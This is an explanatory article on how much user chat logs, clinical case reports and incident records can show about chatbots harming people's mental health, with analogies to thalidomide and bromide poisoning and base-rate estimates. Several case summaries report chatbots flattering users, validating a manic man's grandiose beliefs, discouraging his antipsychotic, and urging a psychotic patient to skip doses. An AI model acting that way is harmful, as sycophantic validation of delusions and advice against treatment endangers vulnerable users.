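# User-submitted chat logs and single-case reports as evidence of harm from AI chatbots

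## What chat logs, case reports and incident records are

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply to a person's messages in ordinary language. Doctors, journalists, lawyers and users have described people who came to harm while using one, including some who developed delusions, refused treatment or died by suicide. Most of this evidence began with one person's story rather than a planned study, often backed by a chat log, which is a record of the messages between a user and a chatbot. People who study the subject disagree about how useful this material is as evidence, which depends largely on the kind of record, who wrote it and what it leaves out.

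### Delusion, psychosis and AI-associated psychosis

Many of the reports concern psychosis. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes it as a collection of symptoms that involve some loss of contact with reality. The typical ones are delusions and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not). The DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) uses this definition in its review of chatbot cases. Engineers also use the word "hallucination" in an unrelated sense, for a false statement that a chatbot produces.

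Psychosis has no single cause. Genetic risk, stress, sleep loss, some prescription medicines, and misuse of alcohol or drugs can all contribute. NIMH cites estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year. At those rates, some chatbot users would develop it each year even if chatbots were harmless.

AI-associated psychosis means psychotic symptoms that arise or worsen alongside chatbot use. The term is not a diagnosis and does not imply a cause. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that he avoids the popular term "AI psychosis" because it implies that AI directly causes the illness. In an earlier article from UCSF (2026), he set out three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, much as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though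 the showers do not cause the mania. A chatbot may also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it may worsen an illness or bring it on sooner in someone already susceptible. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" but state that "induced" has no causal meaning. This seems an awkward choice, since most readers will take the word to mean that AI is the cause.

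A delusion about AI is not enough to count as AI psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, created a separate group for patients whose delusions featured AI but whose notes showed no chatbot use.

### From an event to a record

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event and then slept about five hours over six nights. During that week he talked at length with ChatGPT about what he believed was a spiritual awakening. His partner and a friend became alarmed and went with him to an emergency department. The doctors found a manic episode (abnormally raised mood and energy, racing thoughts, little sleep) with psychotic features,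 and prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He declined it and told them that the chatbot's advice had influenced him. They detained him under mental health law. He recovered over the following months, gave the clinicians a transcript of his chat, and wrote a short account of his own for their article.

The same week could have produced different documents. If he had lost the transcript, he might have written down what he remembered of it. His partner might have complained to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, or gone to a newspaper or a lawyer.

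| Record | Who writes it | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | User and chatbot, message by message; the user normally chooses what to hand over | The messages, as an account export, shared link, copied text or screenshots |
| Reconstructed log | The user, afterwards | An account of the conversation from memory, fragments or screenshots |
| Spontaneous report | A user, relative or professional, unasked | A description of a suspected harm, for a company, regulator or database |
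| News story | A journalist | Interviews, some quoted messages, often the company's response |
| Lawsuit | Lawyers for the user or family | Allegations against the company, with messages that support them |
| Case report | Clinicians, usually those who treated the patient | History, findings, diagnosis, treatment and outcome for one patient |
| Incident record | A database's editors | A short summary of one alleged event, with its sources attached |

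The term "spontaneous report" comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harms after they go on sale, where it means any unsolicited report of a suspected side effect. AI has similar but looser reporting arrangements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, lists companies, users and victims among those who might file reports, and describes uses for the reports that range from spotting new risks to pricing insurance.

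Most people have heard of the problem through news stories and lawsuits. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* is based on ChatGPT users' own accounts of their delusions. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 alone, which alleged psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. A legal complaint can quote a chat log at length, but it presents one party's case, which no court has tested when it is filed.

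A case report is more structured than a chat log, and several case reports together make a case series. *The CARE guidelines*, a checklist that 27 participants agreed on for medical journals, has 13 main items, including a timeline, the diagnostic assessment, follow-up, the patient's own perspective and informed consent. None of the main items is a chat log, so each team decides how much of the conversation to print. Shah and Morrin printed a table of the chatbot's replies, with the patient's side reduced to a few words of context, and a figure with four excerpts. They chose these as illustrations and described the rest, so readers see much less of the conversation than Shah and Morrin did.

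Of the three, incident records are the furthest removed from the event. The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor (2026) say in its manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, that it records allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim.

These documents also draw on one another, so counting them would overstate the number of people involved. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her story now appears in chat logs, a case report, a university news article and citations in later papers. Tong and colleagues drew their cases from media accounts, court documents and an earlier compilation, which itself relied on outlets such as *The New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*.

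### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chat log usually doesn't show everything that shaped a reply, though this is easy to miss because the log reads like the transcript of a conversation between two people.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developer has trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers also train the model to converse, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Tong and colleagues trace sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user, to this stage, because agreeable answers get higher ratings.

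Chatbots normally choose tokens partly by chance, so ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Commercial services do not give fully repeatable results even with the "temperature" setting at zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token. Getting a milder answer by entering a log's prompt into the same chatbot therefore does not show that the log is false.

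The model's input also includes more than the user's latest message. It contains the earlier messages in the same chat, which may strongly influence the model's replies after days of conversation. It also contains a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that the user does not ordinarily see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the company's Claude apps starts with one. Anthropic publishes one version for current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off; other chats use unpublished versions. OpenAI also uses system messages, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply.

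ChatGPT's replies can also draw on information from outside the current conversation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing "custom instructions", stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible influences, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the harmless example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The same mechanism could carry over a user's belief that he has a special mission. ChatGPT may list some of these sources beneath a reply, but the list may be incomplete, and it is not included when the user shares the conversation by link. A saved memory can also remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, so a reply can reflect a conversation that no longer exists in the user's history.

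Last, the model itself changes. Ms. A began on GPT-4o, and her account later moved automatically to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Shah and Morrin's patient put the same prompt into "a different language model", which he doesn't identify, and it suggested he speak to a doctor. He took this as a lesson about safeguards and may well be right, but a prompt pasted into a new chat also lacks the days of conversation that preceded the original, so the missing context could explain the difference as much as the model does. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), a user's account of getting inconsistent answers from ChatGPT, makes the general point that small differences in wording, context or configuration can produce substantially different output.

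### One patient's story and an n-of-1 trial

A case report and an n-of-1 trial both concern a single person, and older medical articles sometimes used "n-of-1" for either, but they are very different as evidence. *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (2015), the reporting standard for such trials, reserves the term for a planned experiment in which one participant goes on and off a treatment repeatedly, in a pattern often written ABAB. The investigators may randomise the order of the periods. They may also keep the patient and the people who assess and analyse the results from knowing which period is which. If the symptoms repeatedly change as the treatment starts and stops, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

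A case report has no such plan and only describes what happened. Sometimes the events come close to what pharmacovigilance calls dechallenge, which is stopping the suspected cause to see whether the harm fades, and rechallenge, which is resuming it to see whether the harm returns. Ms. A's delusions went away in hospital and came back three months later, after she had returned to ChatGPT. In between, however, her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant medication, and she had again slept too little, this time because of air travel. An n-of-1 trial would have changed one of these factors and kept the others as steady as possible.

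### Four questions to keep apart

The man with the transcript is a good test of how many separate things a single record can leave open.

The record of the exchange is a log that the patient supplied himself. Shah and Morrin call it complete, but they allow that he may have prompted the chatbot's flattering manner in a separate chat they can't access. Even a log that accurately shows a conversation can therefore omit instructions that shaped the chatbot's replies.

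Judging whether the chatbot behaved badly means comparing its replies with a standard for what it should have written. It told a man in a manic state that his brain was "finally unboxed", and it discouraged him from taking olanzapine. It also advised him to sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Shah and Morrin judge that its replies as a whole were highly supportive of his grandiose beliefs. That judgement would hold even if he had come to no harm, just as a pharmacist who hands over the wrong pills has made a mistake whether or not anyone swallows them.

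Shah and Morrin are much more reserved about whether the chatbot caused the harm. They call its contribution speculative and consider the drugs the likelier cause. The drugs and the lost sleep are confounders, other factors that could explain the harm. Drug safety specialists handle such cases by causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely it is that a product caused the harm in one patient. The evidence that the chatbot brought on this man's mania is weak. There is better evidence that it influenced his refusal of olanzapine, since he gave its advice as his reason at the time and the transcript contains that advice.

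A single case, however well documented, cannot show how often a harm occurs. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, the exposure, which is the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients with psychosis-worsening chatbot use among 215,712 in mental health care at one American medical centre, but that count depends on what clinicians thought to write down. Reports without a denominator can still yield a signal, which in drug safety means a possible new harm with enough evidence to justify investigation but not to establish it. One way to look for signals is disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others.

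People disagree about what this material can show. Some think single reports deserve serious attention because new harms often appear first in individual cases, and more people could be harmed before population studies are done. Others argue that anecdotes cannot support a claim that chatbots cause harm, since illness, drugs, lack of sleep and selective reporting could produce the same stories. A third group sets causation aside and uses the logs to judge whether the chatbot behaved well or badly, whatever happened to the user.

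## The case for taking single reports seriously

Defenders of single reports argue that medicine usually finds new harms through them. A doctor notices something that should not have happened during a patient's ordinary care and writes it down. Studies come later, because until the first report nobody knows what question to study. Vandenbroucke's *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (2001) made this argument against critics who held that ideas from case reports usually fail on further research, and that the reports do more harm than good by emphasising the bizarre.

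### Why new harms tend to appear first in single cases

Medical researchers commonly rank randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, as the strongest evidence and case reports as among the weakest. Vandenbroucke accepts this ranking for the final evaluation of treatments and tests, but he argues that case reports are good for discovery. They pick up much of what is new (high sensitivity) but may also raise more false alarms (lower specificity). He credits them with prompting most, if not all, of a series of then-recent drug withdrawals, from weight-loss drugs to anti-inflammatory painkillers.

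Trials are poor at finding rare harms, largely because they include too few people. If a drug seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a one in ten chance of including even one case. Studies of psychosis among chatbot users face a similar problem. Suppose that 50 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, which is within NIMH's range. Researchers who followed 1,000 users for a month would expect 0.04 cases, or 0.17 if chatbot use quadrupled the risk. They would probably see no cases either way, so they could not tell whether the risk had increased.

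Vandenbroucke argues that a single report has an unwritten comparison group: the doctor's knowledge of how an illness normally runs and how rarely two things occur together. This is a reply to the obvious objection that a single report has no comparison group. Follow-up research often makes the comparison explicit. On this view, a specialist's surprise is already some evidence, and it counts for more when the specialist has seen many similar patients.

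Vandenbroucke also cites a 1982 review of suspected side effects, in which further investigation showed 35 of 47 anecdotal reports to be "clearly correct". He calls this record "amazingly good", though his brief search found no replication of the review. He explains it with a "rule of four" from research on workplace poisons. A single doctor or agency typically notices a new hazard unprompted only after seeing at least four cases within a fairly short time, and only if the exposure at least quadruples the risk. Effects large enough to be noticed this way have a fair chance of being real.

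The same rule implies that doctors will miss smaller increases in common illnesses. Psychiatric wards admit people with psychosis all the time, so an individual psychiatrist would probably not notice if chatbots raised the number by a third. Clinicians have so far been struck by the part a chatbot appears to play in the illness, which is less surprising than an illness nobody has seen before.

Vandenbroucke also gives an example of a false alarm. In 1888 Paul Ehrlich described the first case of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in a young pregnant woman, and pregnancy has been on the list of possible causes ever since. Yet very few further cases appeared over the next century, given how many women were pregnant in that time. In several of these cases, the anaemia neither improved when the pregnancy ended nor came back in the next one. The later case reports, together with a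 new case series, helped to undermine the link suggested by the first.

### The thalidomide alarm of 1961

Thalidomide is the usual example of a harm that individual doctors found. Rawlins notes in *Case reports* that the first sign that it damaged unborn children came in a letter to *The Lancet*.

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, launched thalidomide as a sedative in November 1957 under the name Contergan and marketed it as completely harmless. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, nobody had given it to pregnant animals, and an early clinical report on 300 patients had no placebo group. In June 1961 Ray Nulsen, an obstetrician in Cincinnati, published a trial that found the drug safe and effective for insomnia in late pregnancy. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* reports that he later admitted under oath that the research director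 of the American licensee, Merrell, had written the paper. Even an honest trial in late pregnancy would have missed the typical limb damage, because that damage occurs in a period of about two weeks starting roughly three weeks after fertilisation.

The first published case of thalidomide injury did not help identify the drug as the cause. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist named Weidenbach described a child with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing. He could find no similar case in the German literature, or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913, and he could not suggest a cause. He did not establish until 1965 that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide.

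On 4 May 1961, the Sydney obstetrician William McBride delivered a baby with phocomelia of both arms, the first he had seen at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. He saw a second about twenty days later and a third on 8 June. He went through the three mothers' case notes and found that the only drug they had received was Distaval, the local brand of thalidomide. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too circumstantial to justify the expense. In a letter published in *The Lancet* on 16 December, McBride wrote that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, while only about 1.5% of babies can be expected to have any abnormality.

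German doctors had far more cases but took longer to find the cause. By August 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, estimated that severe defects of the long bones had increased tenfold in the city. He had asked one affected parent about new drugs and received a list of ten that did not include Contergan. A colleague, Weicker, had collected 20 cases, and Contergan was mentioned in five, but he dismissed the link because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used the drug widely and had no such births.

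Raising the alarm took about two weeks. On 11 November a mother told Lenz that she had taken Contergan. The next day a father from another family said he suspected the drug, because he had read that the tablets could damage nerves. (Doctors had been reporting nerve damage since 1959, beginning with three patients of a neurologist named Voss.) Lenz told Weicker, who rechecked his files and found 34 cases with evidence of thalidomide use. By 16 November Lenz had warned Grünenthal by telephone and in writing. That weekend he told a paediatricians' conference that he suspected a drug, without naming it. The company's representatives met him on 20, 21 and 24 November, warned him of legal consequences if his accusations were false, and offered only a warning label. On 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* ran the story, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug. In a 1992 lecture, reproduced in Whonamedit's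 *Widukind Lenz*, Lenz attributed the withdrawal largely to the press.

By then thalidomide had injured some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

Lenz had told officials that he was acting before he had proof. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, still doubted that thalidomide was the cause, because some mothers who took it had healthy children and some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it. It turned out that women who took the drug after the sensitive period could have healthy babies, and that some products contained it without naming it. Also in April 1962, George Somers, a pharmacologist at the British distributor, reported that rabbits given the drug had young with deformed limbs. Warkany later said "the real proof"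 was that the epidemic disappeared after the drug was withdrawn.

The story supports the defenders' case for acting early. More children would have been injured if Grünenthal had waited for a proper study, and the precaution McBride took in June only meant that his hospital had one fewer sedative. The story is weaker support for treating single reports as proof. Three births raised the suspicion, but confirming it required case collections, the fall in affected births and animal experiments. The doctors also had two advantages that psychiatrists studying chatbots lack. The malformation was almost unknown without the drug, and once the doctors asked the right question, they could check a prescription or a packet to see whether the mother had taken it.

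### Anecdotes that need no confirmation

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further than Vandenbroucke. They argue that some reports of a drug reaction are convincing enough to establish the cause in that patient, with no need for a later study to confirm it. They describe four types:

- The injury consists of the drug, or of a substance that the body makes from it. Some patients taking triamterene, for example, have developed stones made almost entirely of triamterene. A stone with only a little of the drug in it does not qualify, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there.
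- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers from aspirin applied inside the mouth, or tissue damage where a cancer drug has leaked out of a vein.
- A test can reproduce the reaction. To confirm an allergy that needs both a drug and light, doctors put the drug on small areas of skin and shine ultraviolet light on some of them, with drug-free patches for comparison.
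- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product, whether a live vaccine or a contaminated batch.

Aronson and Hauben compare these four kinds of evidence to catching a suspect red-handed, seeing the crime, reconstructing it, and finding the suspect's DNA at the scene. None of the four depends on when the symptoms came and went, which doctors more often rely on. Aronson and Hauben accept that working out how often the drug causes the harm still requires other data.

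Chatbot use leaves nothing in the body that a laboratory could detect, so no report of psychosis after chatbot use can be definitive in this sense. The nearest equivalent would be a dated chat log containing distinctive bad advice that the patient then followed exactly. The best-known medical case involving ChatGPT had a definitive laboratory result but no chat log.

### The bromide poisoning of 2025

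*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within 24 hours he had grown more paranoid, begun to hallucinate sights and sounds, and tried to escape. The doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic.

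The patient's blood tests were hard to explain at first. His chloride was 126 mmol/L (the normal range is 98 to 108), but his sodium was normal, and his anion gap, a measure of the balance between charged particles in the blood, was negative. One possible explanation was bromide, a chemical relative of chloride that the hospital's standard test misreads as chloride. The doctors consulted poison control specialists, used further tests to rule out other explanations, and diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromism was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide, and it may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions.

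As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing the chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online, and used it in place of salt for three months. He had also recently noticed acne, small red growths on his skin, tiredness, insomnia and slight unsteadiness, all of which fit bromism.

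A test for bromide found a level of 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3 mg/L). He received intravenous fluids, and over three weeks in hospital his blood chemistry returned to normal and his psychosis improved. The doctors tapered him off risperidone before he went home, and two weeks later he was still well without it.

The case report is close to conclusive evidence that bromide made the patient ill. His doctors found an enormous excess of it in his blood, his symptoms matched known bromide poisoning, and he recovered after he stopped taking it. He was also short of several vitamins, including B12, and risperidone and better nutrition may have helped him recover. But neither the deficiencies nor the treatment would explain the bromide level, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all the evidence.

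The evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker. The doctors never saw the conversation, and write that they "will never be able to know with certainty" what it contained. They inferred from the dates that he had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. By his account, he had read that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors add that this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT may have given a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry, which he then applied to his diet. Or he may have told it that he wanted to eat bromide, in which case the answer was dangerous. His recollection isn't enough to establish which happened. He also had the idea of giving up chloride before he asked.

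When the doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide. It had a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The model could produce such an answer, which makes the man's story plausible, but the doctors point out that their test doesn't show he received the same one.

Dolan (2025) blurred this distinction in *His psychosis was a mystery*, an article for the news site PsyPost. The article said the chatbot had "reportedly" offered the patient bromide without flagging any health risks or asking why he was considering it, but those details come from the doctors' own query. Several paragraphs later, Dolan does mention that the doctors had no access to the patient's log. OpenAI's reply to the press didn't help establish what had happened either. When Live Science asked about the case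 for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to terms of service that say the product is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

The report is still useful as a warning, regardless of what ChatGPT wrote. Doctors who see unexplained psychosis with an odd chloride reading now have a recent reason to think of bromide and to ask where the patient gets health advice.

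### The CARE checklist

The bromide report is useful partly because it states plainly what was missing. Many case reports are less careful. *The CARE guidelines*, published in 2013 by a group of clinicians, researchers and editors, cite a study of 1,316 case reports from four emergency medicine journals. More than half left out information about the main treatment that readers would have needed to understand or repeat it. Standards already existed for trials and for reports of adverse events, but not for case reports in general. The group interviewed its members, 18 of them met in 2012 to draft a list, and the whole group reviewed it twice.

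The CARE checklist (2013) begins with the title, which should include the words "case report" and the main diagnosis or treatment. Two to five key words should follow, then an abstract summarising the case and its lesson, and a short introduction explaining why the case is unusual.

The clinical facts come next. Patient information covers the main symptoms and the medical, family and psychosocial history, including past treatments and their outcomes. Clinical findings are the important results of the physical examination. The timeline sets out the events in order, as a figure or table, and should include specific dates and times, according to the 2013 paper. Diagnostic assessment covers the tests, any obstacles to a diagnosis, the other diagnoses considered and, where relevant, the likely course of the illness. Therapeutic intervention covers the type of treatment, the dose and duration,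 and any changes with the reasons for them. Follow-up and outcomes should include the patient's view as well as the doctor's, later test results, unexpected events, and whether the patient took the treatment and how this was assessed.

The discussion covers strengths and limitations, the relevant literature, the main lesson and the reasons for the conclusions. EQUATOR Network's *The CARE reporting guideline for writing clinical case report articles* specifies that those reasons include an "assessment of cause and effect". The remaining two items are the patient's own perspective, which the group included after long discussion, and informed consent, which means that the patient or a relative has read and approved the report. If the patient can't consent and no relative can be found, the authors should ask an institutional committee.

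The CARE group says its checklist concerns the quality of information, independent of causality assessment. A report can therefore satisfy all 13 items and still identify the wrong cause. Drug safety specialists have separate scoring scales for judging cause and effect.

Few case reports meet every point on the CARE checklist. In *The quality of reporting in case reports of permanent neonatal diabetes mellitus*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) split the checklist into 23 points and applied it to 105 reports about a rare form of diabetes in newborns. No report met every point. Only 45.7% had a consent statement, 22.9% fully explained the diagnostic reasoning, and none gave the patient's perspective. The patients were babies, so the last requirement is a little unfair, although a parent could have contributed. About half of the reports predate CARE, but the later ones were hardly better, with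 a median score of 28 out of 46 compared with 27 for the earlier ones.

Reviews in other specialties have found similar gaps. *A systematic review of the role of clozapine* in severe borderline personality disorder included 12 case reports, which met nine of the 13 items on average. Ten of the 12 lacked the patient's perspective, and ten fell short on diagnostic assessment. In *Osteomyelitis of the jaws in patients with pycnodysostosis*, a review of 20 reports on a bone disease, only one report recorded which other diagnoses the doctors had considered. That omission is probably the most damaging for anyone trying to work out a cause, because a reader can't tell whether the doctors ruled out the alternatives or never thought of them.

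Few journals require authors to use the CARE checklist. *The reporting requirements of case reports* examined the author instructions of the 50 medical journals that publish the most case reports. It found that 76% offered no reporting guideline, 12% encouraged authors to use CARE and 10% required it.

### Three chatbot cases checked against CARE

Three case reports from 2026 show how this works in practice for chatbots. Shah and Morrin describe the man who became manic after taking psilocybin and other drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose psychosis did not respond to medication. Aquilina's report is a conference abstract and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's is a short clinical article, so neither had room for everything on the checklist.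 The first two rows below are additions to the checklist.

| | Shah and Morrin | Aquilina | Palaniyappan and Krishnadas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Patient supplied a transcript; excerpts printed | Parents found thousands of messages; none printed | None |
| Model | ChatGPT-4o | Not named | Not named; patient called it "Noah" |
| Timeline | Durations in the text; no dates | Durations in the text; no dates | Weeks of treatment and doses; no dates |
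| Other causes considered | Drugs, sleep loss, stress, primary mood and psychotic disorders | Viral illness, energy drinks, family history, stress; physical tests found nothing | Lack of insight, as another reason for skipping doses |
| Follow-up | Through a later six-week admission and discharge | At least two months, with a later depressive episode | About three months |
| Patient's perspective | Written account by the patient | One quoted sentence | A few quoted words |
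| Consent to publish | Publisher requires a statement | No statement | No statement |

The entry on consent for Shah and Morrin reflects a rule at BMC, their journal's publisher. *How to write a neurology case report* explains that all BMC journals require a consent section, and that a parent or guardian must consent for a child. A sentence on who agreed to publication would have been useful in Aquilina's report, since the patient was 13 and private messages are part of the case.

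Shah and Morrin's report is clearly the best documented of the three. Readers can see some of what ChatGPT wrote, know which model wrote it, and can compare the doctors' interpretation with the patient's. Its main weakness is that Shah and Morrin evidently could not date the last part of the chat exactly, since they write that it "likely" took place after the patient reached the emergency department. This matters because that part includes his questions about mania and about why he was in hospital. In hospital, a care plan restricted his use of ChatGPT, and he improved over two weeks. But he also stopped taking recreational drugs, slept properly and took olanzapine, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes.

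Aquilina's case is harder to interpret. The girl arrived after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour, with a mild fever and a fast heartbeat. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

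Those replies strikingly resemble her delusions, a detail that population studies tend to lose. But she had asked about ancestors first, and without the messages nobody can tell whether the chatbot introduced the idea of special powers or picked it up from her. Her symptoms also have several other possible explanations. Fever and fluctuating confusion suggest a physical illness, and although Aquilina reports that extensive investigations found no underlying cause, the abstract doesn't list those investigations. The girl had a family history of mood disorder, became depressed about two months later, and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot, so it may have contributed through lost sleep as much as through anything it wrote. Aquilina concludes from the case that unregulated access to AI tools is an emerging risk in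 combination with other factors. That seems a fair reason to investigate, but the abstract does not contain enough to show that the chatbot made a difference to this girl.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas make a narrower, more believable claim. Their patient had already been diagnosed with psychosis, and they don't suggest that a chatbot caused it. He had improved little after six weeks on paliperidone, an antipsychotic, and was spending most evenings with a chatbot called "Noah". According to the report, Noah agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take his medication, and over about three months his delusions became less intense. This fits the idea that he had not been taking his tablets. It is less certain that Noah was the reason, since many people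 with psychosis stop their medication without encouragement. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas also call the case a "scenario" and a "vignette", and do not say whether they changed any details.

The only source the report gives for Noah's advice is what the patient and a peer-support worker described, and their description would now be difficult to check. As part of a safety plan drawn up with the patient, the team had him delete his chat history and turn off the chatbot's memory. That may well have been good care, but it also removed the most direct evidence for the team's account. With his permission, the team could have saved a copy of the chats first in a few minutes.

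## The case against inferring harm from anecdotes

Sceptics can accept that a case report is a good reason to start looking for a harm, but they object to treating it as evidence that a product caused the harm. Davies and Thomas (2016) take a strict version of this view in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*, which discusses a drug that helps people stop smoking. They argue that case reports without a control group are unlikely to establish a cause unless the effect is extremely large, the harm is very rare, and the harm is unrelated to the likely confounders.

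Thalidomide came close to meeting all three conditions, but psychosis after chatbot use fails at least two. Psychosis is uncommon but not very rare, and several of its known causes, such as lost sleep and stress, may also accompany long nights of chatbot use.

Some researchers who suspect that chatbots contribute to psychosis, including Tong and colleagues, raise the same doubts. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism by which chatbots could feed delusions but accept that the illness may come first.

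### How many cases coincidence would produce

Multiplying a published rate of psychosis by the number of users gives a rough estimate of how many people would become psychotic while using a chatbot even if it had no effect on them.

For the rate, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, reviewed 177 studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and pooled those with usable data. They estimated 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. For the users, an OpenAI executive gave a figure of 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT in November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Multiplying the two gives:

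1,200,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 319,000 first episodes a year

That is about 6,100 a week among ChatGPT users, with no contribution from ChatGPT.

Coincidence can also produce the timing in many of the stories, where someone with no history of mental illness falls ill soon after starting to use a chatbot. IT之家 reported that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months. If all of them were first-time users, about 4,400 would have had a first psychotic episode within a month of starting.

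Both inputs are uncertain. *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, a statement by OpenAI, gives only "more than 1 billion" weekly users. Rates of psychosis also vary by place. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* found 31.2 first episodes per 100,000 people per year in rural eastern England, while *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* found 63.1 in two London boroughs. The table shows how much the result depends on these inputs. Its last two rows use assumptions chosen only to test the result.

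| Assumption | First episodes per 100,000 a year | Users | Expected first episodes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 26.6 | 1.2 billion | 319,000 |
| Low end of the pooled rate | 22.0 | 1.2 billion | 264,000 |
| High end of the pooled rate | 31.7 | 1.2 billion | 380,000 |
| Rural eastern England | 31.2 | 1.2 billion | 374,000 |
| South-east London | 63.1 | 1.2 billion | 757,000 |
| Fewer users | 26.6 | 1 billion | 266,000 |
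| Fewer users and half the pooled rate | 13.3 | 1 billion | 133,000 |
| Only the heaviest 1% of users | 26.6 | 12 million | 3,200 |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because most of the published stories involve people who talked to a chatbot for hours at a time. Even among such users, coincidence would produce about 3,200 cases a year, far more than journals have published.

Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. Some users are younger than 18 or older than 64, and 79% of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed took place in Europe, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world. But the estimate leaves out people who already have a psychotic illness and relapse. It also leaves out users of other chatbots. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* puts Google's Gemini at 950 million monthly users, though many of them presumably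 use ChatGPT too.

So a few hundred, or even a few thousand, people becoming psychotic while using ChatGPT is not evidence that ChatGPT harmed them. A rise in psychosis since chatbots appeared would not be enough to show harm either. The London rate rose from 49.4 to 63.1 in roughly the decade before 2012, years before ChatGPT was released.

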